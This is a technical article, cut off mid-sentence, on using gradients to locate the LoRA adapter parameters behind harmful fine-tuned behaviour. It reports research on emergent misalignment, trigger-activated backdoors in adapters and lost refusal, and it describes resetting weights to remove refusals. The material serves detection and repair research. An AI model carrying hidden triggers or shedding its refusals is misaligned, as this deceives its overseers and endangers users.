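# Gradient-based attribution of harmful behaviour to LoRA adapter parameters

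## Low-rank adapters and the question of which parameters cause a behaviour

Gradient-based attribution of harmful behaviour to LoRA adapter parameters is a family of methods for finding which of the parameters (learned numbers) that fine-tuning added to a language model make it behave badly. A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most of its parameters, often billions of them, sit in weight matrices, each of which multiplies a vector of activations, the intermediate values the network computes for a given text, to produce another vector. Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples of some task or style. Fine-tuning can also introduce behaviour that nobody wanted, or that only an attacker wanted. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is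 a kind of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by keeping every change in a small set of new parameters, the adapter. A gradient measures how fast a quantity changes as each parameter changes slightly. When that quantity represents the harm, its gradient yields a score for every parameter in the adapter.

### How an adapter changes a model

Full fine-tuning updates all the parameters, so every fine-tuned copy is as large as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the original weights alone, on the hypothesis that the change a task requires is much simpler than the matrix it applies to. For a pretrained matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns they train two thin matrices instead: $B$, of size $d \times r$, and $A$, of size $r \times k$. The rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. The model then computes with

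$$W = W_0 + \Delta W = W_0 + sBA,$$

where $s$ is a fixed scaling factor (a constant divided by $r$) and $W_0$ stays frozen throughout. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ starts at zero. The weight update $\Delta W$ is therefore zero at the first step, and training sets out from exactly the pretrained model.

The product $BA$ is also a sum of $r$ rank components, each of which is one column of $B$ multiplied by the matching row of $A$. A component adds its column of $B$ to the output, scaled by how far the input points along its row of $A$.

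*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of adapter parameters for one matrix as $r(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$, compared with $n_{\text{in}} \times n_{\text{out}}$ for the full matrix. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 parameters. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ have 65,536 each, or 131,072 in total, which is about 0.8% of the full matrix. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file they had to store for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 on two of the attention matrices in each layer.

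### What switching the adapter off establishes

Setting $s$ to zero restores the original model exactly. Even after the adapter is merged into the weights, subtracting $sBA$ recovers $W_0$, apart from rounding. So if a model answers a prompt harmfully with the adapter on and harmlessly with it off, and nothing else differs between the two runs, the adapter is responsible for the difference. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) makes the same comparison inside the network. It subtracts the base model's activations at a given layer from the adapted model's, and treats the difference as the adapter's exact contribution.

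Anyone who kept the original weights can make this comparison after full fine-tuning too. What LoRA adds is that the candidates are few and come ready divided into rank components. It also makes intermediate settings easy to define. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, scaled adapters gradually from off to on and attributed the resulting change in the model's predictions to individual parts of them. (Their task was harmless: the model learned to make choices on behalf of fictitious characters. They had also trained these small adapters on top of an earlier, frozen one, so "off" in their case restored that earlier model and not the pretrained one. The reference is always whatever the adapter was added to.)

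This does not show which part of the adapter causes the harmful behaviour. An adapter learns several things at once, such as a subject, an answer format and perhaps a harmful disposition, and training can change all of its matrices, including those the harm does not depend on. The parts also interact. A change in an early layer alters the input to every later one, and the network between them is nonlinear, so the effect of the whole adapter is generally not the sum of the effects of its parts. Testing every combination is infeasible, since a model with 32 layers and seven adapted matrices in each has 3,584 rank components at rank 16, and therefore $2^{3584}$ subsets.

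### The harmful behaviours

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks...*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, for instance asserting that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Models trained in much the same way on secure code did not show the effect. *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, a list of follow-up questions from the same team, notes that all the team's openly available models were trained with LoRA. It leaves open how the effect arises and whether it can be separated from writing insecure code. The effect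 also occurs in large models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a fall in alignment after rank-32 LoRA training on insecure code in Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with 235 and 397 billion parameters.

A backdoor is behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger, such as a particular word, appears in the prompt. Betley and colleagues also produced models that were misaligned only when the trigger was present. Backdoors are a practical worry for adapters because people download adapters from public repositories. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 20 summary statistics of each adapter's weight updates. It separated poisoned from benign test adapters with 100% accuracy in three model families. The classifier detects whether an adapter has a backdoor but doesn't identify which of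 its parameters carry it.

The third behaviour is lost refusal, in which a model that used to decline harmful requests starts to comply. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) observed this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct during a short LoRA run on ten harmful examples, and they cite earlier work in which even benign training data weakened refusal. Betley and colleagues directly compared lost refusal with emergent misalignment. They found that models trained on insecure code typically still refused explicit harmful requests, and that models trained to comply did not become broadly misaligned. There is therefore no reason to assume that parameters located for one of these behaviours also account for the other.

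### Attribution, ablation and localisation

Attribution divides responsibility for an outcome among the parts of a system. For a language model, the outcome has to be a number, called the behaviour metric. A common choice is the log-probability of harmful answers minus that of harmless ones. Gradient attribution scores each parameter by how the metric responds to small changes in it. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, computes all the scores together.

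The direct alternative is ablation, in which the experimenter removes or zeroes chosen parameters and measures how the behaviour changes. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares this to lesion studies in neuroscience, where a deficit after damage to a brain region suggests that the region was involved. Most work in interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, ablates activations rather than parameters, replacing them with zeros, an average, or values from another input. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field, treats interventions of this kind as the gold standard for finding what matters, but adds that they take a lot of compute because every candidate needs its own run. Gradient scores are attractive mainly because they avoid these separate runs, but they are only estimates.

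Zero is a somewhat arbitrary value for an activation or a pretrained weight. For an adapter it has a plain meaning, because deleting a rank component takes out one piece of what fine-tuning added and leaves $W_0$ as it was. Atkinson and colleagues deleted whole layers of an adapter in sequence, from one end of a 64-layer model and then from the other, and watched where the learned preferences disappeared. Compared with an earlier checkpoint of the same training run, a later one, which could also describe its preferences accurately, responded to the deletions five or six layers sooner. (A half-deleted adapter is still a model that nobody trained, so a change in behaviour may partly reflect general damage.)

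Localisation is the claim that a particular subset of parameters is responsible for a behaviour. "Responsible" can mean at least three things, and a subset may be responsible in one sense but not in another.

### Changed most, needed, sufficient

The easiest claim to check is that certain parameters changed most during fine-tuning, because this requires only the size of $\Delta W$ and no behaviour metric. It is also a poor guide to the other two claims. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) fully fine-tuned a small model, RoBERTa-base, on ordinary language tasks. They then searched for a small set of parameters whose fine-tuned values, copied onto the pretrained model, would reproduce the skill. They found sets of about 0.01% of the parameters that kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Sets of the same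 size made up of the most-changed parameters did much worse. Size of change was still somewhat useful, since they started their search from the most-changed parameters and many of those survived into the final set. When they trained with AdamW, which is often used for LoRA, they found no small set that worked well unless they added a penalty on parameter movement.

Later evidence from other settings supports the same conclusion. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared the layers whose attention patterns shifted most with the layers holding the components that mattered most for the task, and found the two largely uncorrelated in four fully fine-tuned models. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026), whose setting is closer to adapters, found that training arbitrary subsets of parameters changed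 the weights about as much as training selected ones, but barely changed the model's predictions. Lelle (2026) studied a harmful adapter in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* and found that the type of matrix that grew most under poisoning was not the type whose activations, when replaced, suppressed the backdoor most. The gap between the two types was modest and the comparison used only one clean and one poisoned adapter, so the finding is more an illustration than a result to build on.

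Parameters are needed for a behaviour if it disappears, or at least weakens, without them. They suffice if they produce it with the rest of the adapter off. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer whenever the total push towards it exceeds 1. If two rank components push by 1.2 each, either suffices and neither is needed, so someone who ablates them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither causes the behaviour. If they push by 0.6 each, both are needed and neither suffices. A third component could have the largest weights and push by nothing, because the direction it writes to has no effect on later layers.

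The same split appears in real networks, though less neatly. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes a small circuit that responds to the words "Nobel" and "Peace" in the prompt. Restoring one neuron's activation in a corrupted run is enough to restore the circuit's behaviour, but corrupting parts of a clean run shows that the behaviour also depends on an attention head and on the embeddings of the two words. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) formalises the distinction for a simplified single-block model. The effect of patching a component depends on how much its activation differs between two inputs, the effect of ablating it depends on the activation itself, and without further assumptions neither quantity bounds the other. When several components are redundant, each can be enough to flip the output even though none is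 necessary.

Keeping a subset of the adapter's parameters on and turning the rest off is the same experiment as ablating the rest. One run therefore tests both whether the subset is sufficient and whether its complement is necessary. Testing whether the subset itself is necessary takes a second run, with the subset off and everything else on. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) did both in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*. They taught models invented facts about films, then applied the fine-tuned weights only at certain positions in a sentence. Applying them at the first name and at the last token before the answer recovered nearly all of the new knowledge, while applying them everywhere else recovered almost none. The pair of positions was both sufficient and necessary, although in some cases one of the two was enough by itself. The study tested factual knowledge rather than harmful dispositions,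 but the design carries over directly to an adapter.

### Parameters or training examples

Gradients of adapter parameters are also used to find the training examples behind a behaviour. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines data attribution as ranking training examples by their responsibility for a bad output. It lists DataInf, LESS and LoGra as methods that use LoRA to keep the gradients small enough to handle.

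Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, applied the idea to emergent misalignment. They trained rank-32 adapters on 5,900 pieces of bad advice. The influence of training example $m$ on a behaviour $\phi$ is, in the standard formula,

$$-\nabla_\theta \phi^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell_m,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters (here only those of the adapter), $\ell_m$ is the loss on that example and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. The first factor, $\nabla_\theta \phi$, is the very gradient from which parameter attribution starts. But the formula then sums over all the parameters and returns one number per example, so the information about where in the adapter the influence lies is gone. Paulo and colleagues also compressed each matrix's gradients with a random projection, which mixes the individual parameters together before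 any comparison takes place.

The check is also different, since it involved removing training examples and retraining the model. In a model trained on bad career advice, with a misalignment rate of about 45%, leaving out the most influential fifth of the data lowered the rate to about 40%, and leaving out the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Retraining shows what the model would have become on other data, whereas ablating an adapter shows what the finished model does without some of its parameters, so a good answer to one question can leave the other unanswered.

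## How gradient scores are computed for adapter parameters

To score the parameters of a finished adapter, an investigator chooses prompts and answers and defines a number $f$ that measures the behaviour. The investigator then computes the gradient of $f$ for each example, converts it into one score per parameter, combines the scores across examples and ranks the parameters. Standard software computes the gradient automatically, so the choices that shape the outcome are in the steps before and after it.

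### Prompts, answers and the metric

The prompts should produce the behaviour with the adapter on but not with it off, since otherwise there is nothing to attribute to the adapter's parameters. Each prompt also needs an answer, because most metrics measure the probability of a particular text. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the weights behind refusal in Llama 2 chat models, using the models' ordinary weights rather than an adapter. They used 420 harmful requests for scoring and another 100 for evaluation, with the model's own refusals as the answers. They also made a second version of the data with only the opening words of each refusal, such as "I am sorry", because the opening largely determines what follows. Their metric counts only the answer's tokens.

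For a harmful adapter, the usual difference in log-probabilities, averaged over the prompts, is

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\big[\log p(y_x^{\text{harm}} \mid x) - \log p(y_x^{\text{safe}} \mid x)\big],$$

where each of the $n$ prompts $x$ comes with one harmful and one harmless answer. The subtraction does a lot of work. A parameter that merely promotes fluent English, or the subject of the question, raises both log-probabilities by about the same amount and so gets a gradient near zero. With the harmful answer alone, such a parameter would score highly. The two answers should match in length and style, or $f$ will partly measure those instead.

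A fixed pair of answers covers very little of what a misaligned model might write. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the expected safety of the model's responses to harmful queries, with a function $R(y)$ that rates each response $y$. Backpropagation can't pass through the random choice of tokens, but a standard identity gets round this:

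$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_y[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}_y\big[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x)\big].$$

One can sample responses, rate them, and weight the gradient of each response's log-probability by its rating. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) used a version of this in *Matryoshka attribution* to study refusal in Llama models. They sampled eight responses to each prompt, had a judge model rate them for harmful helpfulness, and compared each rating with the average for that prompt. Rating sampled responses brings the metric closer to the behaviour people care about, but it also makes the metric noisier, and generating the responses takes time.

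Atkinson and colleagues used a metric that needs neither reference answers nor a judge. It is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the next-token predictions of the full model and those of the same model with its adapter scaled down. They computed it only at the position where the model chose between two options or, when it reported its preferences, at the positions that determined the numbers. When the adapter is at full strength, the two models are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. A score that used only the gradient at the full model would therefore be zero for every parameter, so Atkinson and colleagues took gradients at partial adapter strengths.

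### The gradients of A and B

Backpropagation runs the text forward through the model once and then works backwards from $f$. For one adapted matrix, let $G = \partial f/\partial W$. This matrix has the same size as $W$, and each of its entries is the rate at which $f$ changes with the corresponding entry of $W$. A small change $dW$ therefore changes $f$ by $\langle G, dW\rangle$, where the brackets mean multiplying two matrices entry by entry and adding everything up. Since $W = W_0 + sBA$ and $W_0$ is frozen, the only possible changes are

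$$dW = s\,(dB\,A + B\,dA).$$

Substituting this gives $df = \langle sGA^\top, dB\rangle + \langle sB^\top G, dA\rangle$, and hence

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial B} = s\,GA^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial A} = s\,B^\top G.$$

The gradient of each factor contains the other factor. For instance, a column of $B$ has a large gradient only if changing $W$ along the matching row of $A$ would affect $f$.

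Computing the adapter gradients does not require storing $G$. A weight matrix acts at every token, so $G$ is a sum over token positions, $G = \sum_t g_t x_t^\top$, where $x_t$ is the input to the matrix at token $t$ and $g_t$ is the gradient of $f$ with respect to the matrix's output at $t$. The gradient of $B$ is then $s\sum_t g_t (Ax_t)^\top$, and $Ax_t$ has only $r$ entries. The gradients of both factors therefore need no more memory than the adapter.

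*SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) points out that removing $m$ parameters one at a time takes $m+1$ forward passes over the data, while one forward and one backward pass give the derivatives for all of them. Even on a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-3B, a rank-16 adapter has 29.9 million parameters, so removing them one at a time would take about 29.9 million forward passes.

LoRA training starts with $B = 0$, so at that point $\partial f/\partial A = sB^\top G = 0$ for any data and any metric. In *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observed that a gradient ranking made before training therefore gives every parameter in $A$ a score of zero. In their adapter, the top-scoring 10% of all parameters, just under three million, lay entirely in $B$. A random selection from the whole adapter includes parameters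 from both matrices, so the two selections are not directly comparable, and the team built an experiment around that difference.

Before training, the scores for $B$ equal $sGA^\top$. They are nonzero but not very informative, because $A$ still has its random initial values and a different seed would give different scores. Multiplying the gradients by the weights doesn't help, because the weights in $B$ and the gradients in $A$ are zero, which makes every product zero.

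The problem does not affect a trained adapter, because $B$ is no longer zero. It also does not affect PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that, as Sun and colleagues note, initializes both matrices from the principal singular components of the pretrained weights. An early checkpoint may still have a milder version of the problem, because $A$'s gradients are small while $B$ is small.

### Absolute gradients and gradient times weight

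The simplest score is the size of the gradient, averaged over examples:

$$\mathbb{E}_x \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right|.$$

Sun and colleagues computed this score on 64 examples, using the ordinary training loss as $f$. Scoring took 64 steps, or 12.8% of the 500 steps they used to train on each task.

A parameter's absolute gradient measures how sensitive $f$ is to a small change of fixed size in that parameter, regardless of the parameter's own size. A parameter of 0.0001 can therefore score very highly even though deleting it would hardly change the adapter. Multiplying $B$ by 10 and dividing $A$ by 10 also changes the scores, making every gradient in $A$ ten times larger and every gradient in $B$ ten times smaller, although the adapter still computes exactly the same thing. A ranking that combines entries of both matrices by absolute gradient thus depends partly on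 an arbitrary division of scale between them.

The size of a gradient also depends on the text. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) computed absolute gradients for the ordinary weights of GPT-Neo 125M, a very small model, on paragraphs it had memorised and paragraphs it had not. The gradients were larger overall for the unmemorised paragraphs, and the researchers attribute this to those paragraphs being less probable under the model. A large gradient on harmful text may likewise mean only that the text is improbable under the model.

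Gradient times weight corrects for the size of the parameter:

$$\theta_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_i} \approx f(\theta) - f(\theta \text{ with } \theta_i = 0).$$

The product of a parameter and its gradient is a first-order estimate of how much $f$ would fall if the parameter were set to zero. Rescaling $B$ and $A$ so that $BA$ stays the same doesn't change this score, because multiplying a parameter by a constant divides its gradient by the same constant.

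Lee and colleagues derived the same quantity differently. They attached a switch $c_i$ to every parameter, with 1 for present and 0 for removed, treated it as continuous, and differentiated the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to it at $c_i = 1$. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) gives the result, known as the SNIP score, as $|\theta_i\, \partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \theta_i|$. Wei and colleagues applied it to language models, and the rank-allocation method AdaLoRA uses the same product for LoRA matrices. The same idea applied to activations instead of weights is called attribution patching.

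SNIP drops the sign of the gradient score, but the original reason for doing so doesn't apply to harmful adapters. Lee and colleagues were pruning image classifiers before training, and they kept connections with a strong effect in either direction because training could still use them. In a finished adapter, the sign is worth keeping because it separates the parameters that produce the harm from those that suppress it.

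*Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* starts from a more general form, in which the estimated effect of changing a parameter is the gradient times the change. Setting an entry of $\Delta W$ to zero deletes it and also returns it to its starting value. The entries of $A$ start at random values, so setting one to zero removes its contribution but doesn't return it to its starting value.

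### Counting the same effect twice

A small example shows what goes wrong when one adds these scores up. Take $s = 1$ and a single rank component on a 2 by 2 matrix:

$$B = \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\end{pmatrix},\quad G = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix},\quad BA = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 2\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose $f = \langle G, BA\rangle$, so that $f$ is linear in the weight update. Then $f = 2 - 1 = 1$ with the adapter on and 0 with it off, so the adapter's true effect is 1.

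The gradients are $GA^\top = (1, -1)^\top$ for $B$ and $B^\top G = (2, -1)$ for $A$. Multiplying by the weights gives scores of 2 and −1 for the entries of both $B$ and $A$. The scores sum to 1 for each matrix, so the total is 2, twice the true effect.

Each score is exact when only its own entry is set to zero. Zeroing the first entry of $B$ lowers $f$ from 1 to −1, and zeroing the second raises it from 1 to 2. The same holds for the entries of $A$. The error comes from adding the scores for $A$ and $B$ together, which counts the effect twice, because deleting either matrix already removes all of it.

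The scores of $B$ always sum to $\langle B, sGA^\top\rangle = \langle G, \Delta W\rangle$, and those of $A$ sum to $\langle A, sB^\top G\rangle$, which is the same quantity, so adding the two totals counts it twice. This also holds for each rank component separately. The factor of two doesn't affect rankings of whole components or whole matrices by their signed totals, because it applies to all of them equally. It does matter when comparing summed scores with the measured effect of an ablation, or when reporting what share of the total behaviour a set of parameters accounts for. Counting only the scores of $A$ or only those of $B$ avoids the problem, as does scoring the entries of $\Delta W$ directly. In the example, the entries of $\Delta W$ have scores of 2, 0, 0 and −1, which sum to 1.

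### Squared gradients

A third score averages the squares of the gradients:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right].$$

These values form the diagonal of the empirical Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly a model's predictions change when its parameters change. The full matrix also has entries for every pair of parameters, so for the 29.9 million adapter parameters above it would have roughly 900 trillion entries. *Lacuna Inc. at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), a competition entry that combines LoRA with this score, therefore keeps only the diagonal.

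Squared gradients are most common in unlearning, which aims to make a model forget certain texts without losing the rest. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) treats a parameter as important for generating the texts to forget if its squared gradient on them is high. The paper's method, FILA, scores the pretrained matrices this way and uses the scores to initialize a new adapter. The same formula works just as well on the entries of an existing adapter.

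Squaring gradients before averaging them can give a different score from averaging them first. If a parameter's gradient is +1 on one example and −1 on another, the average of the squares is 1, but the square of the average is 0. *Lacuna Inc. at SemEval-2025 Task 4* squares the gradient of each batch, which makes the scores depend on the batch size. Squaring each example's gradient separately avoids this, but it prevents the usual efficiency gain from processing many examples together.

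Squaring the gradient removes its sign, so the score doesn't show which direction of change would reduce the harm. *FIRM* (2026), an unlearning method for models whose training data is spread over many clients, uses Fisher values only to measure sensitivity. It gets the direction from signed task vectors, which are the differences between fine-tuned and original weights.

The average squared gradient is also the gradient's variance plus the square of its mean, so a parameter can score highly because its gradient varies widely between examples or because it always points the same way. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes VILA, a follow-up to FILA that corrects for a non-zero mean to isolate the variance. This correction is doubtful when looking for harmful parameters, since the search is meant to find parameters that consistently push towards harm.

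### Integrated gradients

All the scores so far use the gradient at a single point, the finished model. Integrated gradients average it along a path from a reference state. For an adapter, the path is its strength $\beta$ going from 0 to 1. The score for one entry of the weight update is

$$\Delta W_{ij} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial W_{ij}}\bigg|_{W_0 + \beta \Delta W} d\beta.$$

If all the adapted matrices change together, their entries' scores sum exactly to the difference in $f$ between having the adapter on and off. This follows from the chain rule and holds however nonlinear the network is.

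One can also score $B$ and $A$ themselves, by scaling both by the same factor $t$ from 0 to 1. In the example, the gradients at $t$ are $t(1,-1)^\top$ for $B$ and $t(2,-1)$ for $A$. The average of $t$ over the path is ½, so the scores are 1 and −½ for $B$, and the same for $A$. Each factor now gets ½ and the total is 1, as it should be. The even split is general. Scaling both factors by $t$ scales $\Delta W$ by $t^2$, and substituting $\beta = t^2$ in the integral shows that the scores for $B$ equal

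$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, B \odot (s\bar{G}A^\top),$$

where $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication and $\bar{G}$ is the average of $G$ over all strengths $\beta$. The expression for $A$ has the same form and the same total.

In practice, one averages the gradients computed at several points along the path. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IGU-LoRA*, applied integrated gradients to $\Delta W$ to decide how much rank each matrix should get during training, because the gradient at a single point can vanish where the network has saturated. Dividing the path into $N$ intervals requires $N+1$ gradients, so they also proposed a version that needs only three per batch, taken at the two endpoints and one random point between them. The printed formula for this version gives the endpoints half of the total weight, compared with a combined $1/N$ under the full rule. For a constant gradient, the printed formula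 also returns $2/N$ of the correct value. The extra weight on the endpoints could change a ranking, though the wrong scale wouldn't.

Expected gradients are a cleaner way to approximate the integral. Each example needs one backward pass, at a random point on the path, and the average over many examples approaches the integral's value. Arora and colleagues used this method as a baseline, applying it to the difference between a Llama model's base and instruction-tuned weights, with the path running from one to the other. The procedure is the same for an adapter, where the path runs from adapter off to adapter on.

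The closest example on actual adapters comes from Atkinson and colleagues. They took gradients at $K = 7$ evenly spaced strengths, the same for all the adapter's matrices, and averaged over 50 inputs, which makes 350 backward passes per task. For the matrix at site $m$ the score was

$$a^m = \sum_t \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \delta_{m,t}^{(k)} \odot \nabla_{m,t}\,\mathcal{L}(\beta_k), \qquad \beta_k = \frac{k - \frac12}{K},$$

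where $\delta_{m,t}^{(k)}$ is the adapter's unscaled output at token $t$ in step $k$, $\nabla_{m,t}$ is the gradient with respect to what the adapter actually adds there, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the KL divergence. Each number in $a^m$ belongs to one output dimension, and therefore to one row of $\Delta W$.

They then checked how many steps were needed. Their main result was a difference between two groups of adapters in how similar the scores were on two tasks. This difference was 0.06 with one step, 0.10 with two or three, and 0.31 with four, and it settled to 0.26 by seven. Stopping at three steps would have missed more than half of the effect. Four steps may well not be enough for another model or metric, so this check is worth repeating each time.

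The 2 by 2 example shows how much the choice of score can matter:

| Score | Entries of $B$ | Entries of $A$ | Backward passes per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gradient | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times weight | 2, −1 | 2, −1 | 1 |
| Squared gradient | 1, 1 | 4, 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1, −½ | 1, −½ | one per step |

Absolute and squared gradients give both entries of $B$ the same score, although deleting the first lowers $f$ by 2 and deleting the second raises it by 1.

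*NLSR* (Yi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared several scores as part of a repair method for Llama 3 8B with rank-128 adapters. SNIP ran in 387 seconds. Wanda, which multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its inputs and needs no backward pass, ran in 122 seconds. The overlap between the neurons selected by SNIP, Wanda and the paper's own score was always above 0.6. Each method appears to have selected about 30% of the neurons, so chance alone would give an overlap of about 0.3. The methods therefore agreed much more than chance would predict, but there were still substantial differences in which neurons they selected.

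### Combining the examples

Each example produces a score for each parameter, and one can average these scores with or without their signs. Suppose a parameter has a gradient times weight of +3 on half of the prompts and −3 on the other half. Its signed average is 0 and its absolute average is 3. Both are correct, because deleting the parameter would leave the average of $f$ about the same but change $f$ on every prompt.

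Wei and colleagues take the absolute value of each example's score before averaging. This finds weights that affect the behaviour in either direction, which suits their question of which weights refusal relies on. The signed average is better for predicting how a deletion will change the overall rate of harm. If a parameter has a large absolute average but a small signed one, the prompts may not all involve the same mechanism.

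If the metric falls as the adapter is turned on, the most important components have the most negative scores. This was true of the divergence Atkinson and colleagues used, so they reversed the sign before plotting. It is also true of the loss on harmful answers, because a lower loss means more of the behaviour.

### Contrastive scoring and the final ranking

A parameter can score highly on harmful data simply because the model uses it for all kinds of tasks. Arora and colleagues used expected gradients to score the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for refusal, then reset the top 1% to their base-model values. Most refusals disappeared, but the model's score on an instruction-following test also fell from 74.7 to 47.5.

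Contrastive scoring tries to prevent this by computing a second set of scores on harmless data and dropping the parameters that rank high on both. Wei and colleagues did it with a set difference,

$$S(p, q) = S^{\text{safety}}(q) - S^{\text{utility}}(p),$$

where $S^{\text{safety}}(q)$ contains the top $q$% of weights on refusals and $S^{\text{utility}}(p)$ the top $p$% on ordinary instructions. For a harmful adapter, harmful answers take the place of refusals. They ranked the weights within each row of a matrix, so that no row could fill the list by itself. If a row has 1,000 weights and both percentages are 5, there are 50 candidates. If 30 of these are also among the top 50 on ordinary instructions, 20 remain.

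Researchers choose the percentages, and Wei and colleagues searched over values from 0.1 to 90 for each. The number of parameters left at the end therefore depends on the cut-offs as well as the model. The choice of harmless data matters just as much. For an adapter trained on bad medical advice, it should include good medical advice, because comparing against cooking recipes would leave in parameters used for medicine in general.

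FILA avoids the cut-offs by dividing a parameter's Fisher value on the data to forget by its value on the data to keep. However, this ratio can be large even when both values are negligible: 0.002 divided by 0.0001 is 20, while 5 divided by 1 is only 5. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) turns the comparison into a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the parameter's change by it, so a tiny change stays tiny. The paper proves that weights from Fisher values always lie further from one half than weights from absolute gradients. This makes sense because Fisher values square the gradients, which turns a ratio of 3 to 1 into 9 to 1.

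One can also build the contrast into $f$ itself. Stoehr and colleagues combined a term for forgetting memorised paragraphs with a second term, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions on other paragraphs, meant to protect everything else. This works as a training objective, but the second term contributes nothing when scoring the original model, because a model's divergence from itself is at its minimum and so has zero gradient. Atkinson and colleagues' metric has no gradient when the adapter is fully on for the same reason. Stoehr and colleagues report that the scores looked much the same with and without the second term, as one would expect. A contrast inside $f$ has to use a term that still has a gradient at the finished model, such as the log-probability of fixed harmless answers.

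## Choosing what to score: entries, rank components, matrices or layers

A gradient score can apply to a single entry of $B$ or $A$, a rank component, an entry or row of the weight update $\Delta W$, a whole matrix or a whole layer. The choice determines how precisely the scores locate the behaviour. It also determines whether they describe the model or only the adapter file, because many pairs of $B$ and $A$ produce the same $\Delta W$, and some scores depend on which pair the file contains.

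### One update, many pairs of factors

For any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $M$, replacing $B$ with $BM$ and $A$ with $M^{-1}A$ leaves the product unchanged, because $BMM^{-1}A = BA$, so the model gives exactly the same outputs. The rescaling by 10 in the previous section is the simplest case. In general, $M$ also mixes the columns of $B$, and the rank components become different matrices that still sum to $BA$.

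A small example shows the effect on scores. Take $s = 1$ and two rank components with

$$b_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad a_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix},\quad b_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad a_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0 & -1\end{pmatrix},\quad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\0 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Let $f = \langle G, \Delta W\rangle$ as before, with $G$ equal to the identity matrix. Then $f$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $\Delta W$, and each component's score is the sum of its diagonal entries. The first component scores +1 and the second −1, so the first appears to produce the harm and the second to suppress it.

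Now rotate the factors by 45 degrees, using

$$M = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two components become

$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\1 & -1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\-1 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

They still add up to the same $\Delta W$, but the diagonal entries of each one cancel, so both score 0.

Since $f$ is linear, every score equals the exact effect of deleting that component, so the gradients don't cause the problem. Deleting the first original component lowers $f$ by 1, while deleting either rotated component leaves it unchanged. Ablation has the same problem, because "delete component 1" is a different experiment for each pair of factors.

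Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves that the components stay the same only if $M$ does no more than rescale and reorder them. Kim also shows that there is no upper limit to how much the deletion of one component can change $\Delta W$. For instance, the update above is also the sum of

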